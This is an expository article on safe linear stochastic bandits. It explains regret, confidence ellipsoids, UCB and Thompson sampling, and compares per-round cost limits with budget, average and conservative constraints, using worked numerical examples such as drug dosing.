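# Safe stochastic bandits: maximising reward when every round must respect a linear safety limit

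## The problem: choosing actions when both the reward and the safety limit must be learned

A safe linear stochastic bandit is a mathematical model of repeated decision-making. In each of T rounds, a learner, usually an algorithm, picks an action and sees a noisy reward. The action also has a cost, whose mean must stay at or below a fixed limit in every round. At the start, the learner does not know how rewards and costs depend on the action, so it must learn this by acting while already subject to the limit. Drug dosing is a common example. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) treats the benefit to the patient as the reward and toxicity as the cost, with a threshold that toxicity should not exceed.

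### Bandits, exploration and regret

The model extends the multi-armed bandit, whose name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. The basic version has K actions, or arms, each with its own fixed reward distribution, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the original application was medical trials, where doctors wanted useful data about treatments while harming as few patients as possible.

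An arm yields data only when it is played, so the learner has to divide its rounds between exploration (trying arms to learn about them) and exploitation (playing the arm that looks best so far). Pure exploitation can fail badly, as a two-arm example in Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows. Arm 1 always pays 1/2, while arm 2 pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A greedy learner tries each arm once, then always plays the one with the higher average. With probability 1/4, the single trial of arm 2 pays nothing. The learner then never tries arm 2 again, so it can't correct its estimate, and it earns 1/4 less per round on average than it would by playing arm 2.

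Regret is the standard measure of such losses. It is the total mean reward that the learner gives up over T rounds, compared with always playing the best arm:

R(T) = Σₜ (mean reward of the best arm − mean reward of the arm played in round t).

Some authors call this quantity pseudo-regret, because it compares means and ignores random variation in individual payouts. The stuck greedy learner has regret proportional to T. The regret of a learner that improves grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For K unrelated arms, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

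### Estimating a linear reward

With thousands of arms, or infinitely many, trying each one is hopeless. The linear bandit gets round this by describing every action as a vector x of d features and assuming that its mean reward is the inner product ⟨x, θ⟩, where the reward parameter θ is an unknown vector shared by all actions. Playing x_t in round t produces the reward

r_t = ⟨x_t, θ⟩ + noise.

Under a linear model, one observation gives the learner information about many actions, including some it has never tried. This matters even more when there is a safety limit, because the learner can find out about a risky action by playing harmless ones. If the actions had nothing in common, it would have to play an action to learn whether it is dangerous.

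The usual estimate of θ comes from regularised least squares. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) writes it as the vector θ̂ that minimises

Σₛ (r_s − ⟨x_s, θ⟩)² + λ‖θ‖²,

a sum over past rounds plus a penalty on large vectors, with a weight λ > 0 that the user sets. The solution has a closed form,

θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σₛ r_s x_s, where V_t = λI + Σₛ x_s x_sᵀ,

and both sums run over the rounds before t. The matrix V_t records how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space. Every time it plays an action, V_t grows in that action's direction and nowhere else.

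An estimate alone says nothing about its own error, and the learner needs an error bound both to explore sensibly and to stay safe. Textbook confidence intervals do not directly apply here, because each action depends on the noise in earlier rounds. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, derived a bound that tolerates this dependence and holds in all rounds at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies in every one of the ellipsoids

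{ v : (v − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (v − θ̂_t) ≤ β_t² }, t = 1, 2, …

These are the confidence sets. A convenient form of the radius, which much of the safe bandit literature uses, is

β_t = R √( d · log( (1 + (t − 1)L²/λ) / δ ) ) + √λ · S.

Here R measures the size of the noise (its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R), L is an upper bound on the length of any action vector, and S is an upper bound on the length of θ. The learner must know all three.

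The two terms of β_t correspond to two sources of error. Substituting the reward equation into the formula for θ̂_t gives

θ̂_t − θ = V_t⁻¹ Σₛ (noise in round s) x_s − λ V_t⁻¹ θ.

The sum contains the accumulated noise, which the square-root term of β_t bounds. That term increases with the noise level and the dimension, and only logarithmically with the number of rounds and with 1/δ, so asking for a failure probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred is fairly cheap. The remaining piece, λV_t⁻¹θ, is a bias: the penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, and √λ · S bounds the effect. A larger λ therefore increases the bias, while a smaller one leaves the estimate less stable when data are scarce. (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues write β_t for the square of this radius, which can confuse a reader who compares papers.)

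For a single action x, the ellipsoid gives an interval for the mean reward ⟨x, θ⟩, which differs from the estimate ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ by at most β_t w_t(x), where w_t(x) = √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x). The width w_t(x) is small when the learner has played often in the direction of x. With K unrelated arms, each with its own coordinate, w_t is 1/√(N + λ) for an arm played N times, so it shrinks at the same rate as the typical error of an average of N samples.

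Suppose d = 2, R = 0.1, L = √2, λ = S = 1 and δ = 0.01. The radius β_t grows slightly, from about 1.30 in the first round to 1.49 after a thousand rounds. The ellipsoid still shrinks because V_t grows much faster, but only in the directions the learner has tried. If the learner chose the action (1, 0) in all thousand rounds, it would know that action's mean reward to within 0.05, while its error bound for (0, 1) would be 1.49.

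### Two rules for choosing actions

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, plays the action whose reward would be highest if the uncertainty resolved in its favour:

x_t = the action x that maximises ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(x).

An action can score well because its estimated reward is high or because the learner knows little about it, so the rule explores without a separate exploration schedule. The general principle is called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

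Optimism limits regret because an action can cause a large loss only if it is poorly explored, and playing it makes it better explored. Suppose the confidence sets are correct, and let x⋆ be the best action. Its true reward is at most its upper bound, which is at most that of x_t, since x_t has the highest upper bound. The upper bound of x_t exceeds its true reward by at most 2β_t w_t(x_t), so the loss in round t is also at most 2β_t w_t(x_t).

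The widths cannot stay large for long. Foster and Rakhlin show that, for actions of length at most 1 and λ = 1, the squares w_t(x_t)² sum to at most 2d log(1 + T/d) over T rounds. Combined with the factor √d in β_t, this gives regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of actions.

Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, explores by randomising. In its original Bayesian form the learner keeps a probability distribution over the unknown parameter, draws one value from it in each round, and plays the action that would be best if that value were the truth. Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, showed that the Bayesian reading is optional. The learner can simply perturb the least-squares estimate,

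θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t,

where η_t is a random vector, and then maximise ⟨x, θ̃_t⟩. Multiplying by V_t^(−1/2) makes the perturbation large in directions with little data and small elsewhere.

The distribution of η_t has to satisfy two competing conditions. In any given direction, η_t must extend at least 1 with some fixed probability p, so that the sampled parameter is optimistic often enough. It must also rarely be too long, or the learner would act on badly overestimated rewards. A standard normal vector works. It exceeds 1 in any fixed direction about 16 per cent of the time, but its total length is around √d, which is why the regret bound for linear Thompson sampling is of order d^(3/2)√T, a factor √d worse than for UCB. But Thompson sampling is easier to compute, because once θ̃_t is drawn, the learner chooses an action by maximising a linear function, whereas UCB requires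 maximising jointly over actions and parameters, which is NP-hard in general.

### The safe problem, stated exactly

The safe version adds a second unknown vector, the cost parameter μ. Action x has mean cost ⟨x, μ⟩, and the learner knows the safety limit τ. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) describes each round t as follows.

1. The learner receives the set of available actions. It may be the same in every round, or it may change with the context, for instance with the patient who has just arrived.
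2. The learner chooses an action x_t from the set.
3. It observes a reward ⟨x_t, θ⟩ + noise and a cost signal ⟨x_t, μ⟩ + noise, and adds both to its data.

The learner must satisfy

⟨x_t, μ⟩ ≤ τ for all t = 1, …, T, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The position of "for all" means that the probability applies to the whole run, so with δ = 0.01, the chance of any violation in a run is at most 1%. A weaker guarantee, that each round separately is safe with probability 0.99, would allow an average of 100 violations in a run of 10,000 rounds. The stronger guarantee is achievable because the confidence sets of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues hold in all rounds simultaneously. However, if a run does contain a violation, the condition doesn't limit how many violations occur or how large they are.

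This constraint differs from related ones in two ways. It must hold in every round, so a low cost in one round cannot offset a high cost in another, whereas under a budget it could. It also applies to the mean cost ⟨x_t, μ⟩, which the learner never observes directly, rather than to the noisy cost that actually occurs.

The benchmark for regret changes too. Comparing the learner with the best action overall would punish it for obeying the limit, so the comparison is with the best safe action x⋆, the action with the highest mean reward among those with ⟨x, μ⟩ ≤ τ:

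R(T) = Σₜ ⟨x⋆ − x_t, θ⟩.

If the action set changes from round to round, so does x⋆. The benchmark is demanding because it assumes knowledge of both θ and μ from the start.

As in the ordinary linear bandit, the noise is assumed not to have heavy tails, and the lengths of actions and parameters have known bounds. The additional assumption is that the learner knows at least one safe action x₀ in advance, with mean cost c₀ below τ. This is necessary because the limit applies from the first round, before there are any data. In many papers x₀ is the zero vector, which has cost zero under any μ and is therefore safe whenever τ is positive.

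The safety limit also invalidates a step in the optimism argument, which compares the upper bounds of x_t and x⋆. This comparison is valid only if the learner could have chosen x⋆. A safe learner can choose only actions it can already certify as safe from its data, and early on x⋆ may not be among them.

### What the learner sees of the cost

Papers on the safe problem differ on whether the learner observes costs at all, and this easily overlooked difference affects which results apply in each setting.

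Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, study a model in which reward and cost share one unknown parameter. Their learner minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward. Write m for their unknown loss vector (they call it μ). Action x has mean loss ⟨x, m⟩, and the constraint is ⟨Bx, m⟩ ≤ c, where the learner knows the matrix B and the limit c. It observes noisy losses but never the value of ⟨Bx, m⟩. To convert this to rewards, set θ = −m, so that reward is negative loss. The cost of x then becomes

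⟨Bx, m⟩ = ⟨x, −Bᵀθ⟩,

which is the general safe problem with cost parameter μ = −Bᵀθ and limit τ = c. Regret is unchanged, since an excess loss is the same number as a missing reward.

If B is the identity matrix, the constraint caps the loss itself. Any action that minimises loss then satisfies the cap, because the zero action is available and its loss of zero is below the positive limit c. If B is minus the identity, the constraint caps the reward, which conflicts directly with the objective of maximising it.

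*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) gives the cost its own parameter μ, unrelated to θ. After playing x_t, the learner sees the reward and a noisy cost measurement, ⟨x_t, μ⟩ + noise. It runs least squares twice on the same actions, once with the rewards and once with the cost measurements. Both estimates use the same matrix V_t, and each gets its own confidence ellipsoid. If each ellipsoid misses its true parameter with probability at most δ/2, both contain their true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ.

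With a shared parameter, the learner has only one vector to learn, but playing an action may not reveal whether it is safe. When the learner measures costs, the error bounds for the reward and cost of x both contain w_t(x), so playing x reduces both uncertainties. When it infers costs through B, the uncertainty about the cost of x is β_t w_t(Bx), which depends on data in the direction Bx. Suppose B swaps the two coordinates of a two-dimensional action. The cost of (1, 0) then depends only on the second coordinate of m, but playing (1, 0) gives information only about the first, so the learner cannot find out whether the action is safe by repeating it.

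Results for one model therefore do not automatically apply to the other. Pacchiano and colleagues, who measure costs, note that their regret rate does not immediately carry over to the known-matrix model, except in special cases such as convex action sets with B equal to the identity. (Their remark uses the reward convention, in which that choice of B caps the reward.) Assuming a known B is reasonable in applications where the link between the objective and the constraint is known from the engineering. A measured cost with its own parameter is more natural for drug toxicity, since there is little reason to think that a drug's toxicity is a known transformation of its benefit.

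### A running example

As an example with measured costs, let the actions be all points of the square [−1, 1]², with the parameters θ = (0.9, 0.23), μ = (0.55, 0.31) and τ = 0.11 from one of the simulations of Moradipari and colleagues. An action x = (x₁, x₂) then has mean reward 0.9x₁ + 0.23x₂ and mean cost 0.55x₁ + 0.31x₂. The known safe action is the zero action, whose mean reward and cost are both 0, so its margin τ − c₀ is 0.11.

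| Action | Mean reward | Mean cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.13 | 0.86 | no |
| (1, −1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | no |
| (0.764, −1) | 0.457 | 0.11 | yes, exactly at the limit |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.18 | 0.11 | yes, exactly at the limit |
| (0.128, 0.128) | 0.145 | 0.11 | yes, exactly at the limit |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | yes |

Without the limit, the best action is the corner (1, 1), with reward 1.13, but its cost is nearly eight times what the limit permits. Scaling that action towards zero until it meets the limit gives (0.128, 0.128), with a reward of only 0.145. The best safe action, about (0.764, −1), lies in a quite different direction. Lowering x₂ from 0 to −1 reduces the reward by 0.23, but it also reduces the cost by 0.31, which leaves room to increase x₁ and gain about 0.51 in reward. A learner that knew θ exactly but knew nothing about μ could not find this trade-off.

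The example also shows why regret and safety must be measured separately. A learner that always plays (1, 1) earns 0.673 more per round than the benchmark, so its regret is negative even though it breaks the limit every time. Always playing (0, 0) is safe, but regret then grows by 0.457 per round.

The best safe action has zero slack, so estimation errors in opposite directions have very different consequences. Suppose the learner knows everything except the first coordinate of μ, whose true value is 0.55. If it estimates 0.60, it plays (0.70, −1), which is safe but loses about 0.057 of reward per round. If it estimates 0.50, it plays (0.84, −1), whose true cost of 0.152 exceeds the limit of 0.11.

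## Limits on every round compared with budgets over the whole run

In the running example, a learner that always plays (1, 1) has negative regret and breaks the limit in every round. Learners with low positive regret also play unsafe actions, and they cannot avoid doing so when the arms have nothing in common.

### Why low regret does not make a learner safe

Regret is a sum, so it doesn't show how the losses are spread across rounds. A regret of 20 over 10,000 rounds could mean losing 0.002 in every round, or losing 1 in each of 20 rounds and nothing in the others. The difference matters a great deal for a patient or a power grid.

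In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that some of this concentrated loss is unavoidable. Suppose each arm pays 0 or 1, arm k has mean reward p_k, and the best arm has mean reward p⋆. Take any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T, whatever the means are. When T is large, it must play each inferior arm k on average at least about

log T / kl(p_k, p⋆)

times, where kl(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is small when a and b are hard to tell apart.

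The logarithm comes from the need to avoid wrongly dismissing an arm. If arm k were in fact slightly better than the current favourite, a learner that dropped it after some bad luck would lose reward in every remaining round, so the chance of this mistake must be of order 1/T. That chance shrinks roughly like exp(−n · kl(p_k, p⋆)) after n observations of the arm, so n has to reach log T / kl(p_k, p⋆). For means of 0.5 and 0.6 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 450 plays of the inferior arm.

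The argument applies whether or not arm k is unsafe. An ordinary algorithm ignores safety, so it plays an unsafe arm on the order of log T times if the arm has a low reward, and almost always if it has the highest reward.

Measuring costs helps, but it does not bring the number of unsafe plays down to zero. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, extended the bound to learners that see a cost as well as a reward and know the limit τ. Let q_k be the mean cost of arm k, and let p⋆ now be the mean reward of the best safe arm. If a learner plays every arm other than the best safe one less often than any power of T, whatever the means, it must still play arm k at least about

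log T / (kl(p_k, p⋆) + kl(q_k, τ))

times. The reward term counts only if the arm pays less than p⋆, and the cost term only if the arm exceeds the limit. With τ = 0.5 and T = 10,000, an arm that pays more than p⋆ but has a mean cost of 0.6 needs about 460 plays. At a mean cost of 0.9 it still needs about 25. (The bound is asymptotic, so these figures are rough.)

A learner that never plays an unsafe arm therefore cannot have low regret on every such problem. The linear model can avoid this limitation because playing safe arms also gives information about unsafe ones.

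But linearity alone doesn't make ordinary algorithms safe. Before it has any data, linear UCB estimates every reward as zero, so it picks the action with the widest error bound, which is the longest vector available. In the running example, it picks a corner of the square, and two of the four corners, (1, 1) and (1, −1), break the limit.

### Budgets that stop the process when they run out

One way to restrict a learner is to cap its total consumption. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013) generalised this idea in *Bandits with Knapsacks*. Each play yields a reward and uses up some amount of one or more resources. Every resource has a fixed budget, and the process stops as soon as total consumption of any resource exceeds its budget. The learner tries to maximise its total reward before then. Time is also a resource, with a budget of T rounds.

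A typical problem with a budget over the whole run is a shop with 100 items to sell and 1,000 customers arriving one by one. The arms are prices. If a customer accepts price p, the shop earns p and uses one item. If the customer declines, the shop loses only one unit of time. No single sale can be unsafe, and the learner may sell quickly or slowly as long as total sales do not exceed the stock.

The best policy may have to mix arms. Suppose two arms both pay 1 per play, each uses one unit of its own resource, and there are B units of each resource and plenty of time. Playing one arm throughout earns about B, while alternating earns 2B. Badanidiyuru and colleagues therefore measure regret against the best policy overall, with expected total reward OPT, instead of against the best single arm. With m arms and a smallest budget of B, their regret bound is of order

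√(m · OPT) + OPT · √(m/B),

up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. As a fraction of OPT, the second term is √(m/B). With 10 prices and 1,000 items that is about 10 per cent before constants, so a small budget makes learning expensive even when time is plentiful.

The type of constraint also affects how the learner treats uncertainty. One of the algorithms in *Bandits with Knapsacks* scores arms by an upper bound on reward and a lower bound on consumption. This is sensible under a budget, because underestimating an arm's consumption wastes a few units and the learner can correct the estimate from the resulting data, but the same underestimate could violate a per-round limit.

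### Long-run averages and two ways to count violations

A long-run average constraint drops the stopping rule and requires only that

(1/T) Σₜ ⟨x_t, μ⟩ ≤ τ,

which amounts to a budget of τT for total cost. Consider a limit of 0.5 over 100 rounds. A run with cost 0.5 in every round meets the average, and so does a run with cost 0 in 50 rounds and cost 1 in the other 50. The uneven run breaks the per-round limit 50 times.

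Two measures of violation treat the uneven run differently. Write c_t for the mean cost in round t. The net violation is

max(0, Σₜ (c_t − τ)),

where rounds below the limit cancel rounds above it. The sum of excesses is

Σₜ max(0, c_t − τ),

where they do not.

| Mean cost over 100 rounds, limit 0.5 | Highest running average | Net violation | Sum of excesses | Rounds over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
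| 0.5 throughout | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 for 50 rounds, then 1 for 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 for 50 rounds, then 0 for 50 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.51 throughout | 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The net violation is zero in both uneven runs. Requiring the running average to stay within the limit after every round would rule out the run that starts above the limit, but not the one that starts below it and exceeds it later. The sum of excesses is zero only if every round is safe, so it is the appropriate measure for a per-round constraint. Counting the rounds over the limit can also mislead. The last run exceeds the limit in all 100 rounds, but only by 0.01 each time. Chen and colleagues prefer to penalise the size of each excess because a difference too small to detect in practice can make the count very large.

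They also give an example in which an average constraint forces a good learner to do harm. One arm has mean reward 1/2 and cost 0, and the other has reward 1 and cost 1. Under an average limit of τ, the best plan plays the harmful arm in τT of the T rounds and the harmless arm in the rest. Any algorithm with low regret against that plan must play the harmful arm in a fixed share of rounds. With τ = 0.5 and 100 rounds, the plan yields a reward of 75, compared with 50 for the harmless arm alone. The extra 25 comes from rounds that a per-round limit forbids.

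This advantage depends on there being only two arms. Suppose instead that the action set is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its actions. If a sequence of T actions meets the average limit, then the average of those actions, x̄, is also in the set. By linearity, x̄ has mean cost at most τ, and playing it T times earns the same mean reward as the original sequence. So in the running example, where the actions fill a square, no schedule under an average limit can beat the best safe action. A budget would only give the learner more freedom while it is still learning.

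Algorithms designed for average limits can exceed the limit in many individual rounds. In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, the best policy under either kind of limit was to always play a single safe arm. Over 50,000 rounds, an algorithm for aggregate constraints still played the unsafe arm at least 8,000 times on average, compared with about 550 times for an algorithm that treats each excess as a loss.

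### Conservative bandits: earning the right to take risks

Conservative bandits restrict the reward instead of a separate cost. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, motivate them with a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10 per cent behind its current revenue at any time. The current site is the default arm, with mean reward p₀. For a chosen fraction α, the rule is

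Σ_{s≤t} (mean reward in round s) ≥ (1 − α) p₀ t for every t.

The learner's budget is the left side minus the right side, and the rule requires it to stay at or above zero. Each play of the default arm adds αp₀ to the budget. Playing an arm with mean reward below (1 − α)p₀ reduces it.

Let p₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Each default play then adds 0.05, and each play of an arm with mean reward 0 subtracts 0.45. Nine default plays therefore offset one play of that arm, and 900 offset 100 such plays in a row. If the learner finds an arm with mean reward 0.6, each play of it adds 0.15, so three plays offset one play of the zero-reward arm. The rule constrains the running total at all times, but it doesn't limit how bad an individual round may be.

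In each round, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the arm that ordinary UCB would play. It then computes a lower bound on the budget after that play, using pessimistic reward estimates for all non-default arms played so far. If the bound is at least zero, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the default, which adds to the budget.

With K alternatives to the default, the regret is of order

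√(KTL) + KL/(αp₀),

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual regret, and the second is the price of caution. A simpler strategy, which plays the default until the budget can cover all later exploration, multiplies the usual regret by about 1/(αp₀), or 20 in the example. Wu and colleagues also prove a worst-case lower bound that matches their result up to logarithmic factors. It holds even for a learner that has to meet the rule only in the last round, so requiring it throughout adds little to the worst-case regret.

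*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the rule to linear rewards. Its algorithm, CLUCB, assumes that the baseline's mean rewards are known. It adds up the feature vectors of all its earlier optimistic actions and the one it now proposes, then finds the lowest reward that any parameter in the confidence set gives this sum. It plays the proposed action only if that lowest reward, plus the known rewards from baseline rounds, still satisfies the rule. This is less restrictive than adding up a separate worst case for each action, because a single parameter has to account for all the rewards.

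In this setting, caution adds a term that does not grow with T to the usual regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The permitted shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas the possible loss from exploration grows only like the square root, so after some point the test always succeeds and CLUCB behaves like ordinary linear UCB. By contrast, a per-round limit that binds at the best safe action stays equally tight in every round.

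The rule has several variants. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards actually received instead of their means. According to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), following the baseline may not immediately add to the budget in reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations.

### Permissions that depend on the past

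Under a cumulative rule, whether an action is allowed depends on what happened earlier. In the website example, the learner may not play a worthless arm in the first round, but may play it in the tenth if it has played the default nine times. A shop may sell an item at a given price only while it has stock. Amani and colleagues use this dependence on earlier rounds to distinguish their safe problem from knapsack and conservative bandits.

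With a per-round limit and a fixed action set, the true safe set {x : ⟨x, μ⟩ ≤ τ} is the same in every round, however well or badly the learner has done so far. The certified safe set does change, but only because new data change what the learner knows about which actions are safe.

If each round affects a different person, the type of limit affects fairness. Under a conservative rule, the hundredth patient in a trial might receive a treatment that the rule would not have allowed for the first, only because the patients in between did well. A per-round limit gives every patient the same protection.

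### A reward floor in every round

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, by Kia Khezeli and Eilyan Bitar, applies the baseline idea to each round. It requires the mean reward ⟨x_t, θ⟩ to be at least b in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ_t in round t. The learner knows a baseline arm with mean reward at least b₀, where b₀ > b, and may give up at most b₀ − b in a single round. Unlike the budget of a conservative bandit, any unused allowance does not carry over to later rounds.

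Their algorithm is called SEGE, for Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation. In each round it does the following.

1. It estimates θ by least squares, builds a confidence set and finds the greedy arm, which is the best arm under the estimate.
2. It plays the greedy arm if the lower bound on its reward is at least b and the data cover every direction well enough. The measure of coverage is the smallest eigenvalue of V_t, which is low if the learner has neglected any direction. This has to be at least c√t, where c is a constant set by the user.
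3. Otherwise it explores by playing (1 − ρ)x + ρu, where u is a random arm and x is a safe arm. For x it uses the arm with the highest lower bound if that bound is at least b₀, and the baseline if not.

Exploration is safe if the weight ρ is small enough. SEGE assumes that the arms form an ellipsoid. If h is half the length of its longest axis and S bounds the length of θ, the mean rewards of any two arms differ by at most 2Sh. Replacing a share ρ of the safe arm with another arm therefore lowers the mean reward by at most 2ρSh, so the mixture stays above the floor if ρ is below (b₀ − b)/(2Sh).

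In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, the arms form a disc of radius 1 centred at (1, 1), and θ is (0.6, 0.8). The baseline's reward is 2.24, and the floor is 80 per cent of that, about 1.79. Random arms on the edge of the disc have mean rewards from 0.4 to 2.4, so playing them directly would often fall below the floor. The formula gives the random arm a weight of ρ = 0.224 in its mixture with the baseline. Even with the worst arm, the mixture has a mean reward of about 1.83, which is above the floor.

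The expected regret of SEGE is at most C√T log T for some constant C, as long as the permitted risks δ_t do not shrink too quickly. This is close to the best rate possible when there is no floor.

A floor in every round also implies the cumulative rule. If b = (1 − α)b₀ and the risks δ_t add up to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every round is above the floor, and adding up the rounds gives the conservative constraint relative to b₀. The cumulative rule does not imply a floor in every round. Khezeli and Bitar ran SEGE and CLUCB 250 times each on the problem above. CLUCB, which is designed only for the cumulative rule, fell below the floor early in learning, while SEGE stayed above it in all 250 runs. SEGE's regret grew faster at first and then slowed. The experiment used a single two-dimensional problem, so it illustrates the trade-off but does not show its typical size.

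*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) allows any convex, compact action set that contains the unit ball, and a baseline action that changes from round to round. In each round, the learner must earn at least (1 − α)r_b, where r_b is the current baseline's mean reward. One of the paper's two algorithms uses Thompson sampling and has regret of order √T log^(3/2) T, while the other uses UCB and has regret of order √T log T. Both play a mixture of the baseline and a random vector when data are scarce.

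They need these fallback rounds only on the order of log T times, whereas the bound for SEGE is of order √T. The difference comes from how much data each method requires before it stops exploring in this way. For the best action x⋆, the lower bound on reward is at least

⟨x⋆, θ⟩ − 2β_t w_t(x⋆).

The learner can therefore certify x⋆ once 2β_t w_t(x⋆) is no larger than the gap between the reward of x⋆ and the floor. If κ is the amount by which x⋆ beats the baseline, that gap is κ + αr_b. The width w_t(x⋆) is at most L divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of V_t, so it is enough for that eigenvalue to reach

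(2Lβ_t / (κ + αr_b))².

This threshold grows logarithmically with t, and each fallback round adds, on average, a fixed amount of data in every direction. SEGE's threshold is c√t, which takes many more such rounds to reach. The overall regret is of order √T in both cases, up to logarithmic factors, because the remaining rounds account for most of it. A stricter floor makes the fallback phase longer, and the bound on its number of rounds scales with 1/α⁴.

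The derivation relies on the fact that a reward floor, like a cap on losses, never conflicts with the objective. The action with the highest reward always meets the floor, with slack of at least αr_b. In the running example, by contrast, the action with the highest reward is unsafe and the best safe action has no slack. Moradipari and colleagues also treat a floor on a separate quantity with its own unknown parameter, but they assume that the reward-maximising action does at least as well on that quantity as the baseline, which rules out the conflict in the running example.

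### Floors for several agents or several tasks

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) extends the per-round floor to a network of N agents that all play the same action but have different reward parameters. After choosing an action, the agents repeat it for several rounds while they exchange information with their neighbours, until each has a good estimate of the average reward across the network. Pooling the observations reduces both the effect of noise and the regret by a factor of √N, but the agents must spend rounds communicating.

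The floor in this model applies in every round, but to the network's average reward, so a high reward for one agent can offset a low reward for another. For example, an action that gives one agent a mean reward of 1 and another a mean reward of 0 has an average of 0.5, which satisfies a floor of 0.4.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) applies a floor to each task separately. The tasks have different d-dimensional parameter vectors, which all lie in a common subspace of much smaller dimension r. The algorithm first explores by mixing baseline actions with random vectors, then estimates the subspace from all tasks together and plays greedily.

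They state a regret of order √(r × rounds × tasks), compared with d × tasks × √rounds for solving the tasks one by one. The improvement is smaller than it looks because their full bound also includes a factor that the stated rate treats as constant, the largest singular value of the matrix of all task parameters. If the parameter vectors keep a similar length as tasks are added, this value must grow at least like √(tasks/r). The bound is then proportional to the number of tasks, although it still avoids the factor d.

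The safety guarantee also has a weak point in the greedy phase, where the algorithm relies on a theorem that its estimates are accurate enough instead of checking each action against a confidence set. The proof assumes that the feature vectors are independent draws from a normal distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner chooses its actions based on earlier data.

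### When a budget is the right rule

A budget is appropriate when only the total matters, so a saving in one round can offset extra spending in another. Stock, advertising money and procurement funds work this way. A company with enough cash to survive a few bad days may also reasonably focus on cumulative revenue. In these cases, a per-round limit would sacrifice reward for no benefit by forbidding large purchases that the overall budget could cover.

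Safe rounds cannot make up for unsafe ones when the harm falls on different people or when a single bad round does lasting damage. Chen and colleagues point out that a trial gains nothing by alternating between placebos and effective but harmful doses. Giving some patients a placebo does not undo the harm to others. Similarly, low demand on a power line one day does not prevent an overload from causing a failure the next.

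Both kinds of rule can apply to the same decision. A medical trial may have a fixed budget for materials and a toxicity limit that must hold for each patient. Limiting only the average toxicity would make the problem easier to learn, but it would no longer protect the individual patient.

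## Safe on average or safe in each outcome: what the limit applies to

The cost of a round is uncertain because the outcome of an action is noisy and the learner may pick the action at random. A per-round limit can apply to the cost averaged over both sources of randomness, over one of them, or over neither. All three versions appear in the literature, and each gives a different safety guarantee.

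- A mean-cost limit requires ⟨x_t, μ⟩ ≤ τ for the action x_t that the learner plays. It averages over the noise. The safe problem as defined at the start uses this limit.
- An in-expectation limit requires the average of ⟨x, μ⟩ over π_t to be at most τ, where the policy π_t is the probability distribution from which the learner draws its action. It averages over the noise and the draw.
- A realised-cost limit requires the cost that actually occurs, C_t, to be at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ. It averages over neither.

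Pacchiano and colleagues call the mean-cost limit a "high probability" constraint. The probability in their guarantee is the chance that the confidence sets contain the true parameters in all rounds, not the chance that observed costs stay below τ. Their guarantee for the in-expectation limit has the same form.

### When the mean sits on the limit

In the running example, the best safe action, (0.764, −1), has a mean cost of 0.11, equal to the limit. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.02. A learner that plays this action in every round never breaks the mean-cost limit, but half of the costs it observes are above 0.11, and about one in six is above 0.13.

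Better estimates tend to increase this share, because the learner keeps some distance from the limit while its estimates are uncertain and moves closer as its confidence sets shrink.

Whether a limit on the mean cost is enough depends on where the noise comes from. If a machine runs at a steady temperature and the thermometer is imprecise, half of the readings may exceed the limit although the temperature never does, so a mean-cost limit is the right one. If the noise is real variation between patients, half of the patients may suffer more toxicity than the limit allows. The equations are the same in both cases, so choosing the type of limit requires knowledge of the application.

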